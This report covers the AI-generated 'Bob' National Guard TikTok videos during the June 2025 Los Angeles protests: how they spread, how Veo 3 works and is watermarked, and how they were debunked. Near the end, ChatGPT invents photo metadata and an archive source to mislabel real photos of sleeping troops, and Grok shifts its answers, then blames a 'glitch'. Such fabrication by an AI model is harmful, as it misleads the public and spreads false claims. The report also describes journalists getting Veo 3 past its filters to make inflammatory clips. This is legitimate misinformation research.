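# The AI-generated "Bob" National Guard videos during the June 2025 Los Angeles protests

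## What the "Bob" videos showed and how far they spread

"Bob" was an AI-generated soldier who appeared in short TikTok videos in June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids. He wore a uniform, seemed to be filming himself, and chatted to viewers about his day on National Guard duty. The footage came from an AI model that generates video from written descriptions. Observers have attributed it to Veo 3, which Google DeepMind released in May 2025. The best-known clip collected about a million views before it apparently disappeared from TikTok. By then BBC journalists had called it a fake, and the National Guard soon did the same.

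### The raids, the protests and the troops

On 6 June 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents raided workplaces in Los Angeles and confronted day labourers. They arrested 44 people, according to PolitiFact's *Fact-checking misinformation about the LA protests* (Ramirez Uribe, 2025). Protests began the same day. Many were peaceful, but at others people threw rocks at highway patrol vehicles and vandalised driverless cars. Police arrested hundreds over the following days. The clashes mostly stayed within parts of Los Angeles County, as CBS News noted in *Fake videos and conspiracies fuel falsehoods about Los Angeles protests*, but much of what circulated online gave the impression that the whole city was in flames.

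The National Guard is a reserve military force that state governors normally command, but the president can call its members into federal service. President Trump did so on 7 June in *Memorandum on Department of Defense Security* (2025), which called up at least 2,000 Guard members for 60 days, or for as long as the Secretary of Defense saw fit, and allowed the Secretary to add regular troops. Its legal argument was that protests that directly obstruct federal law are "a form of rebellion". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected and sued. No president had deployed a state's Guard without the governor's permission since 1965, as AP reported in *Trump allowed to keep control of National Guard troops* (2025).

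The first troops reached the city in the early hours of Sunday 8 June. Moore and Czopek (2025), in *Was the California National Guard at LA protests when Trump thanked them?*, put the deployment between 2 and 4 a.m. local time, citing Newsom's office. Trump had praised the Guard's work in Los Angeles more than two hours earlier. On Monday 9 June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called up another 2,000 Guard members, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Newsom v. Trump*. The same day, the military's Northern Command announced that it had activated 700 Marines, according to Tuquero of PolitiFact. "Bob" first appeared that Monday, little more than a day after the real troops arrived.

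### The clips and their audience

The account @maybenotquitereal posted the best-known clip, The Hill reported in *Misinformation rages as protests roil Los Angeles*. The clip had no label marking it as AI-generated. In it, "Bob" greets his viewers and offers them a behind-the-scenes look at how the Guard prepares its crowd-control gear for "today's gassing". In *Fake videos and AI chatbots drive disinformation about LA protests*, an article for The Independent, Dodds also transcribed a follow-up in which an excited "Bob" reports that protesters are "chucking balloons full of oil at us". The National Guard's press release of 11 June, *Guard Identifies AI-Generated Fake Videos* (2025), refers to "several videos" and mentions another in which the soldier eats a burrito through his mask. The Hill connected the account to only one video, so the "Bob" clips may not all have come from the same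 source.

Many commenters called the video a fake, while others seemed to take it as real, according to Lyngaas and Stelter's CNN report, *Social media algorithms boost L.A. protest misinformation in ‘combustible’ environment* (2025). TIME's *AI Is Spreading—and Countering—L.A. Protest Misinformation* (2025) describes a more credulous audience, with thousands of people leaving comments and thanking "Bob" for his service, though some of the thanks may have been jokes. The two accounts could both be accurate if there were enough comments. Neither outlet counted the comments of each kind, so the share of commenters who believed "Bob" was real is unknown.

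The three reported view counts for the video are similar. CNN reported more than 960,000 views as of the afternoon of Tuesday 10 June, and The Hill reported more than 970,000 for the same day. TIME, citing the French broadcaster France 24, reported more than 1 million. These counts are consistent with the video going offline soon after Tuesday, and both CNN and TIME wrote that it appeared to have come down.

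A view is a platform's own count of how often a post played or appeared on a screen. One person can account for several views, and someone who scrolls on after a second may count as much as someone who watches to the end. View counts also don't measure whether people believed the video. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, published an item calling the "Bob" video fake at 12:43 British time on Tuesday, which was 4:43 a.m. in Los Angeles. Both of the dated American counts come from later that day, so some of the views may be from people who sought out the clip already knowing it was fake.

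In other respects the figures are too low, because they cover only one of several videos, on one platform. A 13 June fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, *Misinformation swirls amid LA unrest* (Atkinson, 2025), illustrated the behind-the-scenes clip with a screenshot of a Facebook reel, so copies had spread beyond TikTok. There is no published total for those copies, and a copy might not carry the original account's name.

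The name "Maybe not quite real" reads like a disclaimer and is the nearest thing to a statement of intent. A soldier who brightly advertises "today's gassing" could easily be satire at the Guard's expense. He could equally be bait for attention, the motive Lyngaas and Stelter suggested for unvetted accounts on X and TikTok in general. Nobody has publicly established who made the clips or why. It is also unclear whether TikTok took down the main one or the poster deleted it. CNN asked TikTok for comment, and its article contains no reply.

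This coverage contains no sign of a coordinated operation behind "Bob". NewsGuard's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted about 9,900 posts and articles on the protests from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-affiliated sources. Lyngaas and Stelter describe how Russia's Sputnik circulated a misleading photograph of bricks and how Chinese state media seized on the deployment of Marines, but they draw no connection to "Bob", which they discuss in the same article. The Guard's press release names no maker or campaign. The simpler explanation is that one person with a subscription to a video generator produced the whole series, but this is an inference.

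### Other AI-generated protest clips

Other AI-generated videos circulated alongside "Bob". Dodds describes one on X in which an influencer in a suspiciously clean T-shirt stands in the middle of a riot and asks a masked man why he is rioting. The man answers that he was paid to be there and wants to destroy things. In another clip, a young man announces that he will "peacefully protest" and then throws a Molotov cocktail. Most of the videos The Independent saw played to conservative suspicions of this kind. At least one TikTok account instead posted messages of solidarity with immigrants, and its videos had more than 300,000 views by that Wednesday evening.

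Several of these clips were open or ambiguous jokes, and some carried a parody notice or an AI label. Dodds complains that viewers easily overlook these notices. The article gives no figures, but the complaint is plausible for clips that people watch on a phone for a few seconds and then share. If viewers miss the notice, they can mistake a clip posted as satire for a real report, which makes it hard to say which clips count as "fake".

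There seem to have been few such clips, as TIME counted only "a handful" of AI-generated videos from the protests. By August the genre had spread well beyond Los Angeles. *AI demonstration videos distort reality at a time of genuine global protests* (Tariq, 2025) described a wave of AI-generated crowd scenes from supposed protests in different countries.

### How "Bob" compares with older kinds of falsehood

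Most of the widely shared falsehoods that week required no AI. Some were invented, and many used real videos or photographs from another time or place as if they were current. The actor James Woods posted a photograph of brick pallets on an empty street and hinted that someone had organised the protests. The street was in West New York, New Jersey. Other users cited a Craigslist advertisement offering "badasses" up to $12,500 a week as evidence of paid rioters, but a YouTube prankster had placed it on 5 June, the day before the protests began. DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced a video of a burning Jeep to an illegal street gathering in March 2024. One post on X cited "breaking" reports that Mexico was considering military intervention in Los Angeles, but Atkinson found no credible report behind it.

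| What people saw | What it was | Views | When counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bob" on Guard duty (TikTok) | AI-generated video | over 960,000; over 970,000 | Tuesday 10 June, the day after posting | Lyngaas and Stelter; The Hill |
| Craigslist advertisement for rioters (most-viewed post, X) | Prank | 5 million | after two days | NewsGuard |
| Woods's brick pallets (X) | Photograph from New Jersey | 4.2 million | after three days | NewsGuard |
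| Burning Jeep (X) | Video from March 2024 | nearly 2.8 million | by 12 June | DW |
| Mexican "military intervention" (X) | Invention | over 2 million | Tuesday 10 June, two days after posting | Lyngaas and Stelter |
| Bricks "near ICE facilities" (X) | Picture from a Malaysian building supplier | 820,000 | after three days | NewsGuard |

"Bob" therefore ranks in the lower half of this list, but the comparison is rough. TikTok and X count views differently, and the figures cover different periods. Woods's photograph averaged 1.4 million views a day over three days, while "Bob" got close to a million in roughly one day, which is a comparable rate.

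The "Bob" clip also received less promotion than Woods's post. Woods was a celebrity with an established conservative following, and the cable channel Newsmax showed his post on air on 9 June. No report on "Bob" mentions a politician or well-known figure sharing it. That an obscure account still reached about a million views suggests that the clip held people's attention or that TikTok's recommendation system favoured it, but the available figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

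These reports give no view count for the best-known piece of recycled footage, a video of burning police cars. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas reposted it on Sunday 8 June, commenting that this was not peaceful. Woods had also promoted it. In *A video of a burning police car in Los Angeles* (2025), Tuquero traced the scene to a broadcast by the Los Angeles station KNBC on 30 May 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. X users attached a correction, and Cruz deleted the post. The old clip was persuasive because it exaggerated something that was happening. Vandals damaged police cars that Sunday, and people set five driverless taxis on fire. The clip was also real camera footage, so it had no garbled lettering to alert sceptical viewers.

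The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies online extremism and disinformation, told CNN that dozens of posts on X claimed the government or other hidden sponsors were behind the protesters. Many had over a million views, and only a handful carried a correction. Any one of those posts may have reached as many people as the "Bob" videos, and together they reached far more.

### Claims about harm

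Researchers who spoke to reporters that week mostly discussed the flood of false material as a whole, and their comments apply to the "Bob" videos to varying degrees.

Renée DiResta, who studies online conspiracy theories at Georgetown University, told CNN that the confusion resembled that of the 2020 protests, when people also struggled to tell current footage from sensational old footage. Cruz's clip was itself from 2020. Rumours about planted bricks had also circulated that year, and CBS News traced their return in 2021 and 2022. DiResta said that since 2020 AI-generated images had become more abundant and users had scattered across platforms where they saw different accounts of events. The "Bob" videos are an example of the first change, but the second may have mattered more in June 2025, because there were few AI-generated clips compared with the amount of recycled material.

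James Cohen, a media scholar at CUNY Queens College, argued in remarks to Politico that Dodds quotes that people have learned to distrust pictures but still believe video, because until recently they had no reason to expect fakery on this scale. The grateful comments under "Bob" support this, although the many comments calling him a fake count against it as a claim about everyone, and commenters are a poor sample of viewers. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, saw nearly the opposite trend. He told CBS News that people on both the right and the left had become quicker to dismiss things as fake or staged, and many did dismiss genuine photographs of Guard members asleep on a floor. The same population, and perhaps the same person, can be too trusting of some videos and too quick to dismiss others, depending on whether they like what they see.

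Linvill also made the most serious claim, telling The Hill that each fake story makes the riots seem a bigger story and so makes it more likely that "angry people on both sides" will turn up in person. This is plausible, since "Bob" gave each side something to be angry about: a soldier cheerful about gassing protesters, and protesters who pelt soldiers with oil. But the reactions reporters recorded came from people thanking him or calling him a fake, and no reporter identified anyone who went to a protest or committed violence because of the clip.

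The timing does not support the claim either. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, crowds grew from about 800 people at two sites to roughly 3,500 near the Metropolitan Detention Center, a federal jail downtown, after the Guard arrived on 8 June. "Bob" was not online until the next day, so the videos cannot have caused that growth. An effect on later days is possible, but the published evidence on "Bob" consists of view counts and descriptions of comments, which cannot show one. Measuring an effect would have required asking people at the protests what they had seen and why they came, or comparing the later behaviour of people who saw the videos with that of similar people who did not.

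## How Veo 3 makes such a clip and how it is marked

Whoever made "Bob" needed only a text-to-video generator and a prompt (a written description of the scene). By June 2025 such generators could also produce a speaking voice. Veo 3 is the most likely source of the "Bob" clips, although nobody appears to have published proof.

### From a prompt to a clip

Video contains too much data for a model to generate efficiently pixel by pixel. At 24 frames a second, one second of high-definition footage has about 50 million pixels. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* describes the usual solution, latent diffusion, which Veo 3 applies to picture and sound together.

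The first component is an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. One network compresses a clip into a much smaller set of numbers, called latents, and the other rebuilds the clip from them. Veo 3 has one autoencoder for video and another for audio. The video latents cover space and time, so they capture movement as well as appearance.

The second component is a denoising network. To train it, engineers take the latents of a real clip and mix in random noise. In the standard form of the method, the mixture is:

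noisy latents = *a* × clean latents + *b* × noise

Here *a* shrinks and *b* grows as the noise level rises. The network estimates the noise in the mixture, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of that estimate. After training on many clips at many noise levels, the network can pick out the beginnings of a plausible scene even in latents that are almost entirely noise.

Google used its Gemini language models to caption Veo 3's training clips at different levels of detail, so the network could learn to associate words with sights and sounds. Google gives no details of how Veo 3 processes a prompt. In most generators of this kind, another network converts the prompt into numbers, which the denoising network uses at every step.

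To make a new clip, Veo 3 starts from pure noise. The denoising network removes the noise over many passes, each guided by the prompt. The autoencoders then turn the finished latents into pixels and a sound wave. Because the network denoises picture and sound jointly, the speaker's mouth movements and voice are generated together. The alternative is to generate a silent video and add sound with a second model. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) lists one such pairing, Kling 2.0 with MMAudio, among the rivals in its tests. Human raters preferred Veo 3 overall.

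### Why the selfie format suits it

A user who wants a character to speak can write the line in quotation marks inside the prompt, and Veo 3 generates the speech in time with the scene, according to a prompting guide from FutureFive New Zealand. Google acknowledged in the model card that Veo 3 has trouble keeping complex scenes and complex motion consistent, but a selfie video avoids this problem because it needs little more than one face, one voice and a background. Google DeepMind also says on its product page that natural and consistent speech, particularly in short segments, still needs work.

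Veo 3 clips were also limited to eight seconds. "Bob's" line about balloons of oil fits easily at 16 words, but his opening greeting, as Dodds transcribed it, has 29. Finishing it in one clip would take more than three and a half words a second, so the maker may have joined two clips. Viewers would hardly notice, because real vloggers often cut between takes. TIME's *Google's Veo 3 Can Make Deepfakes of Riots, Election Fraud, Conflict* (2025) suggested that a shot longer than eight seconds was a sign of genuine footage, but warned that this would not last. Google DeepMind now advertises one feature that continues a clip from its last second and another that keeps a character's appearance the same between scenes.

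The "Bob" videos were part of a trend for AI-generated vlogs in which a character, such as Bigfoot or a Biblical figure, seems to hold the camera. According to Know Your Meme, these vlogs spread on TikTok in mid-2025, after Veo 3's release. Google's testers had found that Veo 3 favoured cinematic footage with dramatic angles and frequent cuts. They thought this made it hard to produce realistic "coercive videos", which would look less polished. The vlogs suggest that users had little trouble getting a plain, handheld look.

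### What journalists got Veo 3 to produce

TIME used Veo 3 to make clips of a crowd in Pakistan setting fire to a Hindu temple, scientists with a bat in a Chinese laboratory, an election worker feeding ballots into a shredder, and people in Gaza gratefully receiving American aid. Each clip contained noticeable errors, but several experts told TIME that such clips could still fuel unrest if someone posted them with a misleading caption during a breaking news event.

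TIME closely based one test on a real event. Days after Veo 3's release, a car drove through a crowd in Liverpool and injured more than 70 people. Police quickly announced that the driver was white, to head off rumours about migrants. TIME asked Veo 3 for a stationary car in Liverpool surrounded by police, with people running away, screams in the background, and "a man with brown skin" being arrested as he gets out. The prompt also specified a view from a window above, as if a bystander had filmed it. Veo 3 produced a clip with a Black driver, the falsehood the police had tried to prevent.

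Veo 3's filters blocked many of TIME's prompts, especially those about migrants or violence. They blocked a request for a fictional hurricane on the grounds that viewers might panic, and they generally prevented clips of recognisable public figures such as Donald Trump and Elon Musk. The ballot-shredding clip got through, even though Veo 3 titled the file "Election Fraud Video", so some part of the system had evidently identified the theme.

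Al Jazeera's *Google's AI video tool amplifies fears of an increase in misinformation*, from later that June, describes a test closer to the Los Angeles protests. Al Jazeera asked Veo 3 for a clip of a protester in New York claiming that someone paid him to attend. Within minutes, Veo 3 produced one that appeared to show violent unrest and that Al Jazeera judged nearly indistinguishable from authentic footage. Al Jazeera also typed "show me a bombing in Tel Aviv", then a similar prompt for Tehran, when people in both cities feared missile strikes. Veo 3 generated both clips, as well as fake news reports with ABC and NBC logos and voices that mimicked CNN presenters.

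These tests show that someone with no special skill could make inflammatory clips quickly. Neither outlet published the number of prompts it tried, so their results can't be used to estimate how often the filters failed. The journalists also judged the realism themselves, already knowing that the clips were AI-generated.

Before release, Google's evaluators looked at whether Veo 3 could depict missile or radiological attacks that "circulate as 'real events'" and cause panic. They found that it rendered blasts, missile launches and interceptions inaccurately, and Google concluded that the model lacked the technical accuracy to help bad actors cause harm. Technical accuracy is a reasonable standard for judging whether the model could help someone build a weapon, but it seems the wrong one for a hoax, since a frightened person watching on a phone is unlikely to check the physics.

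TIME criticised a different passage of the same document, where Google wrote that Veo 3 was prone to small errors "that mark videos as clearly fake". TIME read this as playing down misinformation. In context, the remark is about self-replication, tool use and cybersecurity, and Google lists disinformation elsewhere as a possible misuse. But Google was too confident about how easily people would spot the errors.

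### Google's reply and its critics

A Google spokesperson told both outlets that the company was committed to developing AI responsibly and had "clear policies to protect users from harm". Google DeepMind says that it blocks "harmful requests and results". According to Google Cloud's *Veo on Vertex AI video generation prompt guide*, the service blocks prompts that violate its guidelines, and the model card also mentions filtering of finished videos. This filtering competes with Google's aim of making Veo follow prompts as closely as possible. According to the tech report, a generator that refused every request would break no safety rule but would be useless.

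Two of the harshest critics in Al Jazeera's article run companies that sell detection of AI-generated media, so they stand to gain from alarm about it. Ben Colman of Reality Defender said that society was "already behind" and that robust solutions existed, but that the model makers' own solutions were not robust. Joshua McKenty of Polyguard accused Google of rushing Veo 3 out because it was losing to competitors. Google did not respond to McKenty's claims. Sukrit Venkatagiri, a computer scientist at Swarthmore College, also described commercial pressure to release such tools, but criticized the whole industry.

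Al Jazeera reported a more specific complaint from experts, that Google released Veo 3 before its watermarks were fully in place. This is partly right, although the invisible watermark was there from the start. The visible one came later, and for more than a year the public had no dedicated website for reading the invisible one.

### SynthID, the invisible watermark

An AI-generated clip can carry several kinds of mark, and any of them can be lost before the clip reaches a viewer. Google relies most on SynthID, a mark embedded in the pixels and sound frequencies that software can detect but people cannot perceive. In May 2024, Google DeepMind extended SynthID to videos made with an earlier version of Veo, marking every frame (Google DeepMind, 2024). Google told TIME that all Veo 3 videos had contained it.

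A positive reading is good evidence that a tool using SynthID made or edited at least part of a file. It does not establish that the whole scene is artificial, because real footage edited with Google's AI can also carry the mark. A negative reading is much weaker evidence that a file contains no AI-generated content. AIhub's *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* (2025) stressed that the software looks for a watermark and cannot recognise AI-generated content without one.

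When "Bob" appeared, hardly anyone could check a video for the SynthID watermark. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) had announced Google's checking website on 20 May 2025, but only for early testers. Journalists and researchers could join a waiting list, and a footnote said that video detection would follow in the coming weeks. Annie Lab, a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, was one of the testers. Its article *AI video made with Google model confused internet users* (2025) describes how it found SynthID in a screen capture of another viral clip, a fake television report about a pothole in Mexico City. The article came out on 17 June, about a week after "Bob".

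Access has since widened. Google added video checks to its Gemini app on 18 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google's Gemini now lets users verify AI-generated video content*. A user can upload up to 90 seconds of video, and Gemini reports separately on the sound and the picture. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* puts the limit at about ten videos a day. Kohli (2026) announced a standalone site for the general public on 7 October 2026 in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*. It will normally find no mark in a clip from any other company's generator.

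Google has not published accuracy figures for the site, and *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports only a related result. In October 2025, DeepMind researchers reported that a version of the image watermark for outside partners was detected 99.72% of the time under difficult conditions, with false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked images. Google ran this test itself, and only on images, so it is weak evidence of how well the site detects the watermark in copies of a TikTok video.

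Google's guidance on negative results is also inconsistent. The site's FAQ says that a missing watermark does not entirely rule out AI. Google's help page for Gemini says that if the check finds no SynthID, Google's AI did not create or edit the file, but it also says that the check can miss the watermark in an altered copy. The fact-checking site Lead Stories encountered this problem in March 2026 with a video of supposed American soldiers. Gemini found no SynthID and responded that Google's tools had not made the video, which the check could not establish. Gemini still rated the video as probably AI-generated, and Lead Stories had better evidence of that, because the TikTok account had posted dozens of similar clips with different simulated soldiers.

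### The visible watermark

After TIME contacted Google about its test clips, the company said that it would add a visible watermark. Google's *We're bringing Veo 3 to more countries* (2025) announced the change on 30 May, ten days before "Bob" appeared. The watermark applied to all videos except those that subscribers to Ultra, the most expensive plan, generated in Flow, Google's tool for filmmakers, which is designed for assembling clips into longer films. The exception gave filmmakers a clean picture, but it also removed the only mark that an ordinary viewer could have read at the time. Google's spokesperson later told Al Jazeera that "we add a visible watermark to Veo videos as well", without mentioning the exception.

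Anyone who notices this mark can read it without software, but TIME described it as very small. It is also weak proof because, as Annie Lab pointed out, someone can add a Veo logo to authentic footage. Annie Lab therefore looked for other evidence. Google's image search labelled the pothole clip "Made with Google AI", and the earliest post Annie Lab could find, from 13 June, had a caption that mentioned Veo 3. Together with the SynthID reading, these findings made a strong case that the clip was AI-generated.

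### AI labels and the law

TikTok's AI label appears beside a video, not in the picture. The "Bob" video had no label, The Hill noted. Either the poster or the platform can add one, so a label shows only that somebody declared the clip to be AI-generated or that the platform detected it. A missing label shows almost nothing, since the poster may not have disclosed that the clip was AI-generated and the platform may have missed it. Even labelled videos can mislead viewers. In 2026 PolitiFact found labelled videos of fake soldiers that commenters still seemed to think were real.

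Platforms could rely less on the people who post videos if they read embedded marks automatically. Besides SynthID, these marks include Content Credentials, an industry standard for signed records of where a file came from and how people edited it. Colman told Al Jazeera that most platforms did not check such markers, but he sells an alternative. Companies' own checkers can also fail. According to Constantin, Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's tool missed altered copies of images from Meta's own generator.

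The European Union and California have passed laws requiring some of these practices. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. It also requires people who use AI to make deceptively realistic videos to disclose this, with looser rules for obvious satire. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, though the European Commission later proposed extra time for generators already on the market. A 2025 amendment gave California's AI Transparency Act the same starting date. The California law requires large providers to embed a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one and supply a free detection tool. Large platforms must show such information to users starting in January 2027.

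None of these duties applied in June 2025. Even now, the EU's disclosure rule might not cover someone like the maker of "Bob", because it exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The duties on companies matter more in such cases because they don't depend on an anonymous poster's honesty.

### How firmly the evidence ties "Bob" to Veo 3

Al Jazeera presents "Bob" as a result of Google's decision to release Veo 3 before its safeguards were ready, but the article cites no watermark, statement from the maker or other evidence that Veo 3 produced the clip. The National Guard, CNN and The Hill described the videos as AI-generated but named no tool. TIME's article on the protests mentioned "Bob" soon after its own Veo 3 experiment but did not say that Veo 3 had made him. No fact-checker appears to have reported a visible Veo watermark or a SynthID reading on any of the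 "Bob" videos.

Al Jazeera's explanation also does not fit the dates. "Bob" talks about a deployment that began on the weekend of 7 and 8 June, when Google had already been adding the visible watermark for a week, so the delay in introducing it cannot be why the mark is missing. If Veo 3 made the clip, the maker may have been an Ultra subscriber using Flow, or the mark may have been lost.

Veo 3 is a good guess, but the remaining evidence for it is circumstantial. The clips appeared within weeks of Veo 3's release, in a format that its users had just made popular, and their speech matched the picture. The garbled lettering on the uniform fits Google's finding that Veo 3 was poor at generating text, but other generators had the same weakness. Rival systems could also produce video with sound, although Google's raters liked the results less.

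By contrast, Lead Stories could link a video of a fake Mexican soldier to Veo in July 2025 because the watermark was still visible in the corner. Anyone who saved a copy of a "Bob" video could now run it through Google's public detector. A positive result would confirm that a tool using SynthID was involved, almost certainly Veo 3, given that the video shows a talking soldier and dates from June 2025. A negative result would not settle whether Veo 3 was used.

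## How the videos were shown to be fake, and how real photographs were wrongly dismissed

BBC Verify published the earliest debunking with a known time on Tuesday 10 June. Its journalists Olga Robinson and Shayan Sardarizadeh used a TikTok video of Guard troops as the example in a short guide to spotting AI-generated content, and pointed out a police car marked "LAPC" instead of "LAPD". They did not name "Bob", but the video was almost certainly the behind-the-scenes clip, because Atkinson found the same lettering in that clip and Lyngaas and Stelter credited BBC News with debunking "Bob".

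According to Dodds, France 24 also debunked the clip. Neither Dodds nor TIME says when, or describes France 24's evidence. TIME cites France 24's figure of over 1 million views, which is higher than both American counts from Tuesday, suggesting that France 24 recorded it later. The National Guard issued its press release, only a few lines long, on Wednesday 11 June.

Nobody reported how many views the clip had when the BBC's item appeared, so the share of the audience that saw it before then is uncertain. If the clip went up at noon on Monday, Los Angeles time, and gained views steadily until noon on Tuesday, about 70% of those views came before the BBC's item. But the posting time is an assumption, and clips rarely gain views at a steady rate. The Guard's release came too late for most viewers. The clip had passed 970,000 views on Tuesday, and the Washington Examiner's *Fake videos, photos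 turn Los Angeles protests into hotbed of misinformation* put its total before removal at nearly 1 million. TikTok users were also unlikely to come across a BBC live page or a military press release, so the commenters who called "Bob" a fake probably reached more of his audience than any journalist did.

### The Guard's clues

The National Guard listed four "red flags" without explaining them. The first was the name tape, a strip of cloth on the chest of the uniform, which read "Bob". American soldiers wear their surname there, and "Bob" is rarely a surname. A prompt that named the character only "Bob" could have produced this mistake.

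The second was his rank, which read "E-6". This is a pay grade, the sixth of nine for enlisted personnel, and soldiers don't wear it on their uniforms. An E-6 in the Army is a staff sergeant, whose insignia is three chevrons above a curved bar.

Both errors suggest a lack of military knowledge. They are good evidence that "Bob" was not a real Guard member in a regulation uniform, but weak evidence that he was AI-generated, because an actor filmed in a homemade costume could make the same mistakes.

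The gibberish where "U.S. Army" should appear is a rendering error. Every Army uniform carries the same words, so someone sewing a costume could easily copy them. Video generators can produce convincing letters in the wrong order, or shapes that are not letters at all. The strongest of the four clues is the burrito, which the man eats through an intact mask. A camera cannot record that happening, so the footage had to come from a generator or from visual effects.

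Atkinson pointed out two more rendering errors in the behind-the-scenes clip: blurry background figures that disappear, and traffic lights that show red and green at once. The table gives a rough judgment of how the maker could have avoided each error.

| Clue | Kind of error | Would a more careful prompt remove it? | Would a better model remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bob" on the name tape | Military knowledge | Yes, by giving a surname | Probably, without being asked |
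| "E-6" as the rank | Military knowledge | Yes, by describing the insignia | Probably, without being asked |
| Gibberish for "U.S. Army" | Rendering | Only by keeping the lettering out of view | Yes |
| Burrito through the mask | Rendering | Yes, by leaving out the mask or the meal | Yes |
| "LAPC" on the car | Rendering | Only by leaving out the car | Yes |
| Vanishing figures, faulty traffic lights | Rendering | Partly, with a plainer background | Yes |

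Anyone can generate several versions of a clip and post the one with the fewest visible errors. Finding an impossible detail is therefore much stronger evidence that a video is fake than failing to find one is evidence that it is real.

Other AI-generated soldiers that summer had similar faults. A clip of a supposed Mexican soldier helping flood victims in Texas had "MEXICIO" on the name badge, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows AI Mexican Soldier* (2025). A country's name does not belong on a name badge, and the generator also misspelled it. Lead Stories (2025) found mangled text in another clip, in which a soldier denounces Trump, but the Instagram account also described its work as AI satire on its page. That disclosure was better evidence than the lettering because it did not depend on the generator making a mistake.

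### Tracing a clip to its source

Annie Lab's investigation of the fake Mexico City pothole report illustrates the kind of evidence a provenance check looks for. Besides the "Made with Google AI" label, Google's image search showed when Google had first indexed the image and described it as having appeared online recently.

Annie Lab also noticed a TikTok handle in one copy of the clip, which led to the earliest known post, by a self-described AI content producer. It doubted the logos on the reporter's microphone and raincoat too, but thought most viewers would find the movement and speech convincing, so a check based on appearance alone might have gone wrong.

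The method does not always work. Some of Annie Lab's searches with the same Google tool failed to identify the content as AI-generated. Tracing an account requires a copy that still shows its name and a maker who is open about the work. No outlet reported contacting the owner of @maybenotquitereal, an obvious place to start with "Bob", or searching for earlier posts of the clips. The published evidence that "Bob" is fake consists of visual clues and the Guard's statement. The Guard was well placed to know whether he was one of its members, though it did not mention checking its records.

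### The photographs of sleeping troops

At 10:59 on the same Tuesday, less than two hours before its item on the fake soldier, BBC Verify reported that real photographs of Guard members were being dismissed as fake. The San Francisco Chronicle had published the two photographs, which showed Guard members asleep on bare floors, on Monday. Newsom reposted them to attack Trump's handling of the deployment, and his post had passed 30 million views by the time DW's *Fake news surrounding Los Angeles protests* (2025) appeared on Thursday. Critics made two incompatible accusations: that the photographs came from Afghanistan in 2021, and that they were AI-generated.

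The Afghanistan claim apparently began with ChatGPT. *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025) describes one of the earliest replies to Newsom, from a user who asked why the pictures were so grainy. The user attached a ChatGPT answer that placed the soldiers at Kabul's airport. According to that answer, metadata (the technical information stored with an image file) showed that the picture was taken on 19 August 2021, and it appeared three days later in DVIDS, the US military's public image archive. Social media platforms generally strip metadata from uploaded pictures, so a copy saved from X probably would not have contained a capture date.

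Tuquero searched the archive for those days and found neither photograph. Miller reports in *NO EVIDENCE Newsom Used AI Image Of National Guard Troops* that Lead Stories checked the web location ChatGPT had given and found no copy there either. When BBC Verify asked about the pictures, ChatGPT instead linked them to the Guard's deployment to Washington in January 2021. The user who had posted the screenshot ran a reverse image search, found the Chronicle's article and withdrew the claim.

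There was even less evidence for the accusation of AI generation. One X user posted a blurry copy of a photograph with four red arrows and no explanation. Miller examined the Chronicle's sharper version and found that the arrows pointed to ordinary details, such as a hand tucked under a sleeper's head. There were no mangled letters or extra fingers. Laura Loomer, a conservative commentator close to Trump, nevertheless repeated the accusation. According to *The Unrest in Los Angeles* (Dirks, 2025), her post had 341,000 views in two days, and the ChatGPT screenshot had 214,300. Together with a TikTok video and another X post that DW counted, these false dismissals had about 820,000 views, nearly as many as the best-known "Bob" clip. Newsom's post had more than 35 times as many views as the dismissals combined.

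### How journalists authenticated them

BBC Verify, Tuquero, Miller, Dirks and DW ran reverse image searches, which look for other copies of a picture online. None found a copy from before 9 June. This made ChatGPT's Afghanistan claim very unlikely, because the picture it described would have been public for almost four years. The searches could not rule out an unpublished old photograph or a new AI-generated image.

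Dirks and Miller therefore also used Hive, a commercial detector of AI-generated images. Dirks reported that it gave each photograph a 0.1% chance of being AI-generated. This is supporting evidence at best, because detectors make mistakes and the percentage depends on how Hive built and tested its software.

CBS News had much stronger evidence. It compared the photographs with images published by Northern Command and with other videos on social media. Matching signs and pillars showed that the soldiers were in the loading dock area of the Robert Young Federal Building in Los Angeles. An image generator would have had to reproduce the details of that loading dock to match.

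A Northern Command spokesperson then confirmed to CBS News that the picture was authentic. The confirmation is more credible because the photographs embarrassed the administration that had ordered the deployment, so the military had no obvious reason to vouch for them. The photographs cannot settle whether the troops had food and water. Newsom's caption said they had neither, but the spokesperson said they had ready access to both and were resting there because travel to better accommodation was too dangerous.

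### What the chatbots got right and wrong

X users also put such questions to Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot. Asked about the photographs of sleeping troops, it first said they were from Afghanistan in 2021, then suggested the US Capitol in 2021, and finally said it was "9 out of 10 certain" that they were from 2025, according to DW. Grok later posted an apology, quoted by TIME, that blamed a "glitch" and messy training data. Because the chatbot generated that explanation too, it is poor evidence of what went wrong.

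Grok gave correct answers about other images that week. When Cruz reposted the video of burning police cars, Grok dated the footage to 30 May 2020, as TIME reported. It also traced a photograph of shrink-wrapped bricks to a Malaysian building supplier, citing X's user-written corrections, The Guardian and PolitiFact. The Hill found that many chatbot answers accurately identified fake or out-of-context images.

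The record on bricks can look contradictory because it involves two different pictures. Dodds relayed a report that a chatbot had insisted a viral photograph of bricks was probably from the Los Angeles protests, but that photograph was the one from New Jersey that Woods had posted. Dirks and colleagues showed the two pictures side by side.

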